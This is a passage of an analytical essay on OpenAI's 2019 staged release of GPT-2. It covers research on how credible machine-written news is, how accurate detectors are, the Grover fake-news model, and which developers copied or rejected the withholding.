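Judging by what OpenAI wrote, he was right. It never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous, and a precaution taken under uncertainty isn't shown to be a mistake when the feared harm doesn't appear. But most people saw only the headlines. When OpenAI published the full model in November, the security company Sophos still introduced it as the program that had been too dangerous to release, then repeated some of the "jumbled and ludicrous" text that The Verge had got from it. Jack Clark's later comparison with traders who are right about an event but wrong about its timing doesn't remove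 the problem, because an early warning can damage credibility just as a mistaken one does.

According to CSET, policy specialists were mostly pleased with OpenAI's decision. Machine-learning researchers were the most sceptical, and OpenAI needed to persuade them if other laboratories were to hold back their own models. Many of these researchers had opposed secrecy from the start, so it is hard to tell how much the episode itself damaged OpenAI's standing with them.

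### Short delays and plainly dangerous models

Neither Howard nor Zhang ruled out a delay. Howard did not want AI developers to surprise the public with the equivalent of a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. He therefore welcomed the couple of months he thought it would take someone to replicate GPT-2. EFF rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, in which researchers give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before they publicize it. EFF argued that no manufacturer can repair the public's trust in what it reads, and that OpenAI had set no date for ending the delay. Zhang argued that if OpenAI thought GPT-2 dangerous enough to need a short delay, it should commit to publishing the model on a specific day in the near future.

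Howard ended his post undecided, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought publishing the model would lead to misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

If GPT-2 had been plainly dangerous, critics could not have accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm, but their complaint about journalists would have been just as strong. Defenders would have needed access more urgently, and so would outsiders checking the developer's claims, because they cannot know that a model is dangerous if only its maker has tested it. A developer can meet both needs by giving access to vetted groups rather than to everybody, though this would still shut out most academics. Artzi accepts that safety can be a valid reason for restricting models, even though safeguards fail. He compares the choice to leaving a pistol on the table or locking it in a cabinet.

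The objection that others could rebuild the model also applies to a plainly dangerous one, but in that case it is not a reason to publish. Zhang thought society should heavily restrict both access to the most destructive technologies and knowledge of how to make them. He warned that a developer's refusal to publish is not enough by itself, because someone else will make the same discovery within months or years unless an outside authority prevents it. His argument is therefore a reason to withhold a dangerous model's technical description along with its weights. OpenAI had published a paper on how it built GPT-2, and Howard's $100,000 estimate was for a buyer who had that paper.

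## Whether GPT-2 was dangerous and what the nine months showed

In February 2019, neither OpenAI nor its critics had published measurements of how often readers would believe GPT-2's text, and nobody knew how well software could detect it. OpenAI and its partners measured both over the next nine months, while OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Many readers believed GPT-2's news stories, but they found the withheld model's stories only slightly more believable than those of the next-largest model. OpenAI saw people discuss misusing the models but did not see anyone do it.

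### Whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, who founded the privacy group Politiwatch, tested whether GPT-2 could write believable news about foreign policy. They imagined a propaganda campaign in which a person writes a false opening and the model writes the rest. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write 20 continuations. They chose the three most convincing, then showed each of about 500 online respondents either one of these or the real article.

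They described the results in a Foreign Affairs article, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. Of the people who read the real article, 83% found it credible. For the three synthetic versions, the figure ranged from 58% to 72%. About a quarter of readers said they would share the article on social media, whether they had read the real one or a synthetic one.

OpenAI cited the 72% figure in August and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. Kreps and McCain later published the survey with two further experiments in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as a co-author. The figure needs some care because every respondent first read two genuine paragraphs from the Times and, according to the paper's appendix, each version had about 125 readers. With groups of that size, the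 11-point gap between the best synthetic version and the real article is barely statistically significant.

Choosing the texts by hand also raised the scores. Kreps and McCain rejected continuations that had bad grammar or factual errors or strayed from the subject. One rejected text moved from Kim Jong Un to a recipe for a green Easter cake. The 72% measures GPT-2's output after an editor had discarded 17 of 20 drafts. The test was realistic, because a real propagandist could do the same, but the propagandist would still need an editor's time, which is part of the cost that OpenAI feared the model would remove.

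Kreps and colleagues selected stories less strictly than the appendix suggests. They give two examples of errors they screened out: a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee, and a sentence explaining "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But both errors are in stories that respondents read, and most readers still found those stories credible.

In another experiment, Kreps and colleagues had GPT-2 imitate immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, and told some readers that AI had written the text. None of the stories changed attitudes to immigration, and the researchers concluded that credible text is not necessarily persuasive. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, Kreps and McCain warned against taking too much comfort from such findings. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts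 during the 2016 American election, was trying to entrench people's views, and a propagandist might also produce so much noise that people stop listening. An experiment in which people read a news story and answer questions can't test either effect.

### What the withheld model would have added

Kreps and McCain's first survey used a model that anyone could download, so it showed the danger of what OpenAI had already published. To decide whether to release the larger models, OpenAI needed to know how much more convincing they were, and the first comparisons did not settle this. Solaiman and colleagues report that hand-picked stories from the 774M and 1.5B models both scored around 75%, not significantly different from real Times articles, and that one story from the 774M model scored higher than both the real article and the larger model's stories. Picking the best stories also hid how often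 each model failed.

Kreps and McCain therefore repeated the comparison without an editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models, all from the first sentence of the North Korea report, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people read a story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

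| Model | Average credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 |
| 774M | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. The 1.5B model received full marks from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774M model. Readers' ratings of accuracy varied more between models than their ratings of believability, and many readers explained away the mistakes they noticed. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story.

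OpenAI took the 1.5B model's small gain over the 774M model as a reason to publish it. This reasoning had some merit, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an almost equally convincing one is already public. But the larger gain came between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI had published the 774M model in August, two months before Kreps and McCain wrote up this comparison. A developer that compares each model only with the last one it released can also end up publishing much more convincing models through a series of small increases, without ever deciding how convincing a model would have to be to withhold it.

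Fake news was only one of the abuses OpenAI had listed, and some of the others did not need a large model. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which David Adelani and others fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released on the first day, to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing.

### Detecting GPT-2's text

Convincing machine-written text would be less dangerous if websites could recognise and remove it automatically. OpenAI tested its detectors on equal amounts of GPT-2 text and human text.

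| Detector | Text from GPT-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | Smallest model, unrestricted | 88% |
| The same | Largest model, unrestricted | 74% |
| The same | Smallest model, 40 likeliest next tokens only | 97% |
| The same | Largest model, 40 likeliest next tokens only | 93% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Largest model | about 95% |

Software recognises the restricted text more easily, but readers had the most trouble with it in an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and others, which Solaiman and colleagues cite. This may be because the text contains fewer strange word choices. Anyone using GPT-2 to deceive people therefore had to choose settings that would fool either readers or software.

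The 95% accuracy also depended on favourable conditions. OpenAI measured it on passages of 510 tokens, and accuracy dropped below 90% for passages shorter than about 70 words, which is longer than many comments and reviews. When OpenAI trained the detector only on restricted text, it did no better than guessing on unrestricted text, though training on more varied text mostly solved this. An attacker could also fine-tune the model. When OpenAI used the original GPT-2 to detect text from a copy fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy was 76%.

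In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If synthetic text is rare, a less accurate detector can flag more human posts than synthetic ones. Suppose 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts are synthetic, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the synthetic posts, but also 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so only about one in six flagged posts is synthetic.

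In general, let r be the share of posts that are synthetic, s the share of synthetic posts that the detector flags, and f the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged posts that are really synthetic is

(r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

When r is small, f matters much more than s. The table applies the formula to the same 10,000 posts.

| Accuracy on both kinds | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
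|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute saw that a weak detector can still be useful if it hardly ever flags human text. They ran the detector from Zellers's fake-news generator Grover on the output of fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. It missed most of the synthetic text but recognised nearly all of the human text. Suppose a detector catches only 2% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags one human post in 10,000. If a network of accounts published 1,000 synthetic posts, the detector would flag about 20, whereas it would probably flag none if people had written them all. An investigator could not judge a single post this way but would have good reason to suspect the network. However, the Middlebury researchers had only a small sample, and it takes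 a very large one to show that a detector wrongly flags only one human post in 10,000.

OpenAI concluded that websites would have to combine detectors with human judgment and the account data they already used against ordinary spam.

### Extremist text and the search for misuse

The Middlebury researchers also tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. They generated about 50 texts from each copy, compared the texts' most distinctive words and used software to sort the texts by topic. The copies quickly learned the vocabulary and positions of their sources, although one white supremacist text argued against Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual theme.

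This showed that a group with some technical skill could produce a large amount of text in its own style, but not that the text would recruit anybody. The researchers still planned to ask readers, including experts on extremism, whether they could tell it from real writing by such groups.

Solaiman and colleagues report that some users of the forums OpenAI monitored discussed misusing GPT-2 in the first half of 2019, and that a few announced plans to do so. These users showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had died down by the time OpenAI released the second model in May. OpenAI attributed the interest to press coverage of its announcement, which means its warning had also brought the model to the attention of people who wanted to misuse it.

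By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual misuse. It thought GPT-2 still needed too much human supervision to write convincing messages reliably, but that a simple public tool for producing text in bulk could change this.

The forums revealed little about skilled criminals and state agencies, the groups that Solaiman and colleagues considered most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model. OpenAI did know that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

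OpenAI also had some control over the evidence. It did the monitoring itself, and its sharing agreement required partners to get its approval before publishing. Kreps and colleagues disclose that they had early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's partners did publish unwelcome results, including that people believed GPT-2's stories and that the model could imitate extremists. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed any results, but readers had to trust that it had not withheld worse ones.

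### Whether the model was harmless or the delay helped

One explanation for the lack of visible misuse is that GPT-2 was not useful enough to people who wanted to cause harm. Another is that it would have been useful, but OpenAI withheld it until the danger had passed. Comparing the amount of misuse before and after each release could test these explanations. Misuse should have increased when people got a better model if the delay was holding them back, and stayed the same if GPT-2 was of little use to them.

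The months from August to November provide a partial test. Anyone could download the 774M model, which readers found almost as credible as the one OpenAI was still withholding, yet OpenAI saw no misuse. Withholding the largest model can hardly explain this. The people OpenAI observed on forums talked about misuse but did not write code even for the models they had. A lack of skill or interest seems to have held them back more than not having the largest model. However, three months is a short time, and OpenAI itself thought malicious operations would be slow to incorporate a new tool.

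Some indirect evidence covers a longer period. To measure false alarms, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages collected from 2019 to 2021, assuming that people had written all of them. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, both would have flagged about 5,422 pages. They both flagged 5,278. Pages written by AI tend to set off both detectors, so a large amount of GPT-2 text should have pushed the overlap above what chance predicts. It did not, even though the full model was public for two of those three years.

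The researchers do not draw this conclusion themselves, and it has weaknesses. Modern detectors may be poor at recognising GPT-2's text, and data from web pages doesn't cover emails or private messages. But the result fits the explanation that few people found GPT-2 useful for producing text in bulk, whether or not they had access to the largest version. Brundage's later concession that immediate publication would probably have been fine also fits this explanation.

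The delay could still have helped by giving people time to build defences. Evidence for this would be a defence that people built during those months and that later worked. The most obvious candidate is OpenAI's fine-tuned detector, but OpenAI released it with the largest model, so it gave websites no head start. It has also done poorly in later tests. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites evaluations that put its accuracy well below the 95% OpenAI had claimed. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), which tested detectors on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek, ranks it among those most in need of an update and reports that it produced the second-highest number of false alarms.

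Developers still build detectors by fine-tuning language models, so the method has lasted longer than the tool. But researchers could have worked on the method just as well, or better, if OpenAI had published GPT-2 at once, so the case that the delay reduced harm is weak. A government or criminal group may have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing. Records from the platforms that remove fake accounts, or from the groups themselves, could settle this, but forum monitoring could not.

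### How well detectors work now

OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models improved, but detectors have become much better on longer, unedited English texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could tell if a human or an AI had written a text. The best commercial models did as well as specialised detectors and wrongly flagged almost none of 9,687 human documents. That sample is large enough to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy on human text, but not 99.99%.

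*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports similar results for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both very rarely labelled essays as AI-written when applicants had submitted them before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted texts it had labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts.

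Mixed authorship is hard even to define. In one of the tests behind the study of general-purpose models, a human text counts as AI prose if a language model edited it, even if only 2% of the words changed. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the editing passes a threshold. Someone trying to avoid detection can also have another program reword the text. In the DeepSeek test, three leading detectors scored between 81% and 84% on ordinary paraphrases, but 71%, 58% and 52% on paraphrases designed to sound more human.

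Detectors may also work much worse for some writers than for others. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When Liang's team had an AI model revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. Schnell cautions that current detectors may do better.

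Detectors are still unreliable in languages other than English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested five free detectors, including OpenAI's from 2019, on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of human-written passages as machine-generated and tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. When set to flag only 1% of human text, none of the detectors identified machine text well enough to be useful.

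Websites can reduce false alarms by acting only when two detectors agree. In the study of web pages from 2019 to 2021, only 0.3% of the pages were flagged by both detectors. Their mistakes were almost independent, so if they were equally accurate, each must have been wrong about 5.5% of the time. In the forum example, requiring agreement would cut the number of wrongly flagged posts from about 500 to about 30. The forum would catch fewer synthetic posts, but the detectors tend to recognise the same AI texts, so the loss would be smaller than if their successes were also independent.

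These improvements help a teacher judging a full-length English essay more than a platform judging short posts in many languages. The spam, abuse and fake comments that worried people in 2019 are mostly short posts, and the people who make them have a reason to disguise them.

### How far the fears came true

People now produce synthetic text in the quantities that OpenAI feared. The studies of web pages and admissions essays both find a great deal of it, but they measure only whether a machine wrote a text. An applicant who lets a chatbot write an essay may be cheating, but is not spreading propaganda. Neither study measures how much synthetic text is used for propaganda, spam or fraud, so they don't show how much harm it has caused.

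In April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Misleading news had been among OpenAI's main reasons for withholding GPT-2. The change shows which dangers OpenAI prioritizes, but it does not show that disinformation is rare, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in having fewer reasons to withhold a model.

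The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 is also poor evidence about later models. In November 2019, OpenAI predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once their output became more reliable and coherent. Running GPT-2 took some technical skill, and someone had to discard its failures. ChatGPT removed most of that work. Kreps and colleagues' finding that GPT-2's news stories did not change people's views is equally poor evidence about chatbots, which, unlike a news story, can answer a reader's objections.

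Jack Clark criticized the original announcement in *Import AI 375* (2024), describing himself and his colleagues as "wild-eyed technologists" who had used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims" about safety, policy and the future. OpenAI had expressed more doubt in 2019 than this suggests. It correctly warned that machines would make convincing text cheap to produce, but there is little evidence that publishing the largest GPT-2 in February 2019 would have caused serious harm.

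## Which developers copied the staged release and which did not

In August 2019, six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible" and that two teams had "explicitly adopted similar staged release approaches". One team was at Hugging Face. The other, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had built a fake-news generator called Grover. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had a longer list of developers who had thought about how to release their models, including the start-up AI21 Labs, students in Munich and at Brown University, and the software company Salesforce.

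OpenAI had an interest in claiming that other laboratories had copied its staged release of GPT-2, because critics had called the decision a publicity stunt and it would look better if others had done the same. OpenAI's list was also more likely to include developers who discussed their release decisions than developers who published a large model without comment.

In a clear case of imitation, a developer that would normally have published its model held it back because people might misuse it, and got the idea at least partly from GPT-2. Grover comes closest to meeting these conditions. Keeping a model private is not enough to show that a developer copied OpenAI, since a company may want to sell the model or may never have meant to publish it.

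### How Grover writes fake news

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) studied false articles that a language model writes at a person's request. They used threat modelling, a method from computer security in which researchers work out what an attacker would do, and sometimes build the attack themselves, before designing a defence. GPT-2 was not well suited to this because it continues an opening that the user has to write, and the user has little control over the rest of the article.

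Grover gives the user more control by treating a news article as five separate fields. GPT-2 assigns a probability to a text as one long string, whereas Grover models the fields together:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The user supplies a domain, a date and a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". The domain is the website that supposedly published the article, and it largely determines the style. One of the researchers' examples is an anti-vaccine article in the style of the New York Times. The program puts the domain, date and headline in a fixed order, adds a marker for the start of the body, and has the model generate text until it produces the end marker. The model can then invent an author, and finally replace the user's headline with one that fits the article better.

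For this to work, the model must be able to write any field given any of the others. Five fields can come in 5! = 120 orders, which is a lot to learn, so during training the researchers split each article's fields at random into two groups and kept the fixed order within each group. This left only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. They also dropped some fields at random so the model learned to work with missing information.

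In other respects Grover is very similar to GPT-2. It has the same architecture and comes in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters (Grover-Mega). The researchers trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites, published up to March 2019, and tested it on articles from April.

Grover's developers tested how convincing it was by paying people to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, real propaganda, and Grover's versions of both. Readers rated Grover's news below the real news but its propaganda above the original, with an average of 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19. They were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result mostly shows that Grover wrote more polished prose than the propagandists, not that readers believed the claims.

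### How Grover detects fake news

The researchers also turned Grover into a detector. They added a marker to the end of each article and trained the model to use its internal state at that point to classify the text as written by a person or a machine. They trained each detector on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 of Grover's, then tested it on 8,000 others. The table shows how often each detector was right about Grover-Mega's articles, compared with 50% for guessing.

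| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 92.0% |
| Grover, middle size | 355 million | 80.8% |
| BERT, larger version | 340 million | 73.1% |
| GPT-2, second size | 355 million | 70.1% |
| FastText, a simple classifier of word sequences | 11 million | 63.8% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, emphasising that it scored 92% as a detector while the best existing detector scored 73%. But their best Grover detector had more than four times as many parameters as BERT. The Grover detector closest to BERT in size scored 80.8%, so about 11 of the 19 percentage points came from size and about 8 from using the same kind of model as the generator. The comparison did not include the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding when they first published their results.

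Their explanation for the remaining advantage is that any way of generating text leaves traces. If the program draws from all possible words, it occasionally picks a strange one. The model has trained only on human text, so its later predictions get worse after such a slip, and the article drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. The program can avoid this by drawing only from the likeliest words, up to a total probability p, but then it never uses a truly unlikely word, as human writers sometimes do. The chance that all n tokens of a human text fall among the likeliest words is about

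pⁿ

With p = 0.96, the chance that a human-written text contains no words outside the generator's top-p range is 1.7% for 100 tokens and practically zero for a full article. A detector can therefore check whether these unlikely words are missing. It does this best if it ranks words the same way as the generator, as another copy of Grover does. Grover's text was hardest to detect when p was between about 0.92 and 0.98.

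This supports the argument for sharing generators with defenders, but the test favoured Grover because the detector started from a slightly earlier version of the model that had written the articles. An attacker who trained a different model would reduce that advantage. Accuracy also depended on the sizes of the two models. Grover-Mega classified 98.5% of texts correctly when the middle-sized model had written the synthetic ones, but the middle-sized model was only 80.8% accurate against Grover-Mega. Grover recognised GPT-2's news stories with 96% accuracy without having seen any in training, but it did badly in the Middlebury Institute's test on fine-tuned copies of GPT-2.

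Another of the team's experiments bears on OpenAI's decision to publish small models while withholding large ones. The team trained a detector on 5,000 generated articles, at most a few hundred of them by Grover-Mega and the rest by a smaller Grover. It was right about 78% of the time. Without the smaller model's articles, it did no better than guessing. A smaller public generator can therefore help defenders considerably, but not as much as thousands of samples from the model they are trying to detect. OpenAI had published such samples from GPT-2 in May.

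### Sharing Grover with researchers

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student who led the work on Grover, explained its release in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). His team published the code and the two smaller models in June. It gave Grover-Mega only to researchers who applied, and had shared it with more than 30 teams when he wrote. He said OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this arrangement, but criticised OpenAI for showing its best model to journalists while giving researchers only a weaker one.

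The first of Zellers's three reasons for sharing the model was that Grover was not yet very dangerous. A news article is several paragraphs long and refers to many facts about the world, which gives readers and software more chances to notice mistakes. A propagandist also needs text that stays on message, and getting it from Grover would take a lot of work.

He also thought that withholding Grover would not stop a serious attacker. Grover-Mega cost only $35,000 to train, and a well-funded group could probably build something larger. He considered these larger models the real danger and wanted researchers to prepare for them.

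Finally, researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. Zellers considered letting them query the model on a server instead, but expected this to fail because an interface that allowed serious research on defences would not prevent misuse. He concluded that locking research models away "might amplify rather than prevent threats".

These are reasons to publish Grover-Mega. But Zellers wanted to discourage researchers from releasing an attack before there was a defence, and the application form kept the weights from casual users while researchers started work. The form was also much less restrictive than OpenAI's agreements with its four partners. Zellers's team checked each applicant's details and approved more than seven times as many groups as OpenAI had.

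Zellers was not satisfied with his own system, because checking applications took a lot of time and his team had written the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group could release a larger generator the next day under different rules. He wanted researchers and the people affected by the models to agree on common rules. He admitted that he had only a sketch of how this might work, in which researchers could submit a risky model together with code for a smaller version, and reviewers could vote on whether to publish the weights.

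The restriction on Grover-Mega lasted less than four months. On 17 September 2019 the team let anyone download the model, as the notes to Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues' *Code for Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) record. They said that months had passed since they published the paper, that the model was expensive to run, and that people who were not doing research in the area had little use for it because a public web demonstration already existed. They also saw "little harm" in publishing their model because other developers had since published several large language models.

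That last reason makes sense for a single developer, because withholding one of several similar models achieves little. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one decides for all of them whether to release. Grover-Mega then became another large public model that the next developer could cite to justify a release.

### Hugging Face and AI21 Labs

In May 2019, at about the time the Grover team announced its model, Hugging Face published a demonstration of a chatbot based on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of releasing it, and decided not to publish the large model. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it also explained the limitations of chatbots to users. This is probably a case of imitation, because Hugging Face was working with GPT-2 itself, had just seen the argument over its release, and gave ethical reasons. It is less clearly a staged release, since OpenAI used that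 term in August but described no later stage at which Hugging Face would publish the rest. Hugging Face withheld a large model and published something smaller, which is what OpenAI had done in February, before it began to speak of stages.

AI21 Labs is a weaker case. In August 2019 it presented HAIM, a text generator that gave users more control over the output, with a model of 345 million parameters. AI21 noted, in a remark OpenAI later quoted, that this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". It was evidently paying attention to what others had published and chose not to go beyond it, but it did not say there that it considered larger models dangerous. As a start-up, it might also have chosen a small model because it was cheaper to run, or kept a better one back as a product.

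AI21's choice also made its size limit depend on what other developers had published. If 345 million parameters was acceptable because OpenAI had published a model of that size, then 774 million became acceptable later that month, when OpenAI published its third model. A developer who follows this rule avoids adding to the risk but does not reduce it.

Two years later, in *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* (2021), AI21 Labs opened a model with 178 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as HAIM, to anyone who signed up. It hosted the model and kept the weights. The company no longer limited model size to reduce misuse. It said in its press release that it would instead cap the amount of text users could generate.

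### Connor Leahy's change of mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly ended OpenAI's delay on his own. On 6 June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a copy of the largest GPT-2. He said he would publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had taught himself machine learning and had never used the necessary hardware. Google had given him free use of its computers through a programme for researchers, and he had spent about 200 hours on the project.

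Leahy had already published a model he called PrettyBig, which was slightly larger than the second GPT-2 model OpenAI had released and, by his account, the largest version then public. He later withheld only his 1.5-billion-parameter copy.

On the same day, Leahy published an essay of some 11,000 words explaining why he wanted to release the model. He thought, among other things, that it might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him, and promised to change his plans if they did. A week later, he announced that he would not release the model. His second essay was called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, and a post of the same title on the discussion forum LessWrong quotes much of it.

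OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately. He spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, Alec Radford and their colleague Jeff Wu, who told him more about the possible dangers and about how governments and intelligence agencies work. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more thoroughly than its blog post suggested, but he "still wasn't really convinced". Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then changed his mind with an argument about safety norms. Leahy now thought that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to accept some safety norms before then. They should be able to delay a release without ridicule, even when their fears turned out to be wrong. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

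OpenAI and Eric Zelikman had made this argument about practising on a harmless model in February. Leahy accepted it even though he did not think GPT-2 especially dangerous. His case is the best evidence that the argument could persuade someone who was willing and apparently able to publish.

But when Leahy tested his copy of GPT-2 properly, with OpenAI's help, he found it was poor. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* gives the results as perplexities, so lower numbers are better.

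| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy did worse on LAMBADA than the record GPT-2 had beaten. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He thought he knew how to fix his copy, and he thought someone might save computing time by starting from its weights, but he decided not to continue.

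Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the value of Leahy's decision not to release his model. One argued that withholding a model that barely worked was purely symbolic and let Leahy feel part of history after an embarrassing failure. Another replied that his reasons were well argued, and that someone who only wanted approval from important people would have given in after the call with OpenAI. Leahy agreed that the decision was mostly symbolic. He wrote that the failure had at first made him more inclined to publish, because it removed most of the safety concerns, but that he wanted to show good faith for when somebody succeeded.

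One commenter thought that Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing a deadline. But Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy if the announcement had not been public. The most successful coordination in the episode therefore depended on a student publishing an ultimatum and on volunteers arguing with him. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that published large language models openly.

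### OpenGPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did not stage their release. In August 2019, after OpenAI had released the third GPT-2 model, they published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, the accompanying post they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were difficult to replicate. The students had replicated GPT-2 with no experience in language modelling, so many other people could do it too.

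Their second reason was that large language models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text, and they cited the Grover paper as evidence. The Grover team had withheld its largest model but released the code for training one, which made it much easier for the students to replicate GPT-2. They built their program on this code, changing the training objective to match GPT-2's and keeping most of the settings.

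They still had to reconstruct the training data, because OpenAI had published only part of WebText. They followed the outline in the GPT-2 paper, chose their own rules for cleaning the text, and published the dataset. Their model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets.

Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times, without success, to contact the GPT-2 researchers with questions about the model and its evaluation. OpenAI had responded very differently to Leahy in June. The students wanted technical details and did not say they had asked for advice about publishing, so a reply might have made no difference. But OpenAI seems to have missed a chance to talk to them before they released their own model.

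### What it cost to copy GPT-2

Everyone agreed that someone could rebuild GPT-2, but estimates of the cost varied widely, partly because they counted different things.

| Project | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Howard's estimate for GPT-2 | $100,000 | Rented computers, doubled to allow for failed attempts |
| Grover-Mega | $25,000 | Rented computers for the final training run |
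| Grover-Mega | $35,000 | Probably the same run plus $10,000 for collecting the data |
| OpenGPT-2 | $50,000 | The market value of the computing |
| Leahy's copy | €600–800 | His own spending on data and tests; Google provided the training |

The two figures for the cost of training Grover differ most likely because the higher one includes the data. Zellers and colleagues used 256 processor cores for two weeks at $0.30 per core per hour, which comes to about $25,800, and they give the training cost as $25,000. They paid another $10,000 to obtain the news articles. Together, the $25,000 and the $10,000 make the $35,000 that Zellers described in The Gradient as the cost of training.

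The developers who copied GPT-2 did not necessarily pay these prices. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported that free cloud computing, which Google provides to academics, covered the $50,000 for OpenGPT-2. Leahy's computing came from the same source. Google had largely removed cost as an obstacle for academics who wanted to copy GPT-2, although it had not endorsed the students' views.

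None of these figures includes labour, and Leahy's result shows that skill still mattered. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the published description as closely as he could. Even so, differences in the training setup ruined his model. The Brown students succeeded a few months later, starting from better code. Each developer who published details made the next attempt easier, even when they withheld the finished model.

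### Salesforce and NVIDIA

When Salesforce released CTRL, a large language model that gave users more control over the text than GPT-2 did, it included an analysis of the social effects of such models. Solaiman and colleagues count Salesforce among the developers who took release seriously, and say that its decision to publish was a trial of a process that the Partnership on AI was developing. Salesforce may have borrowed the idea that a developer should examine the risks before publishing, but it published CTRL after a careful review instead of withholding it.

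The chip maker NVIDIA trained the largest model, a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, in August 2019. It had more than five times as many parameters as the model OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI wrote that month that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2, so NVIDIA's weights were not public at that point. OpenAI listed NVIDIA's model in its timeline but did not claim that NVIDIA had followed its example. It was right not to, because a company can train a very large model to demonstrate its hardware and have no particular reason to release the weights.

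OpenAI said that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, but it did not name them, and it described the systems under discussion as proprietary. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that some of the groups had also chosen a staged release. Ordinary commercial secrecy explains the others' silence at least as well as OpenAI's example does.

### How much of this was imitation

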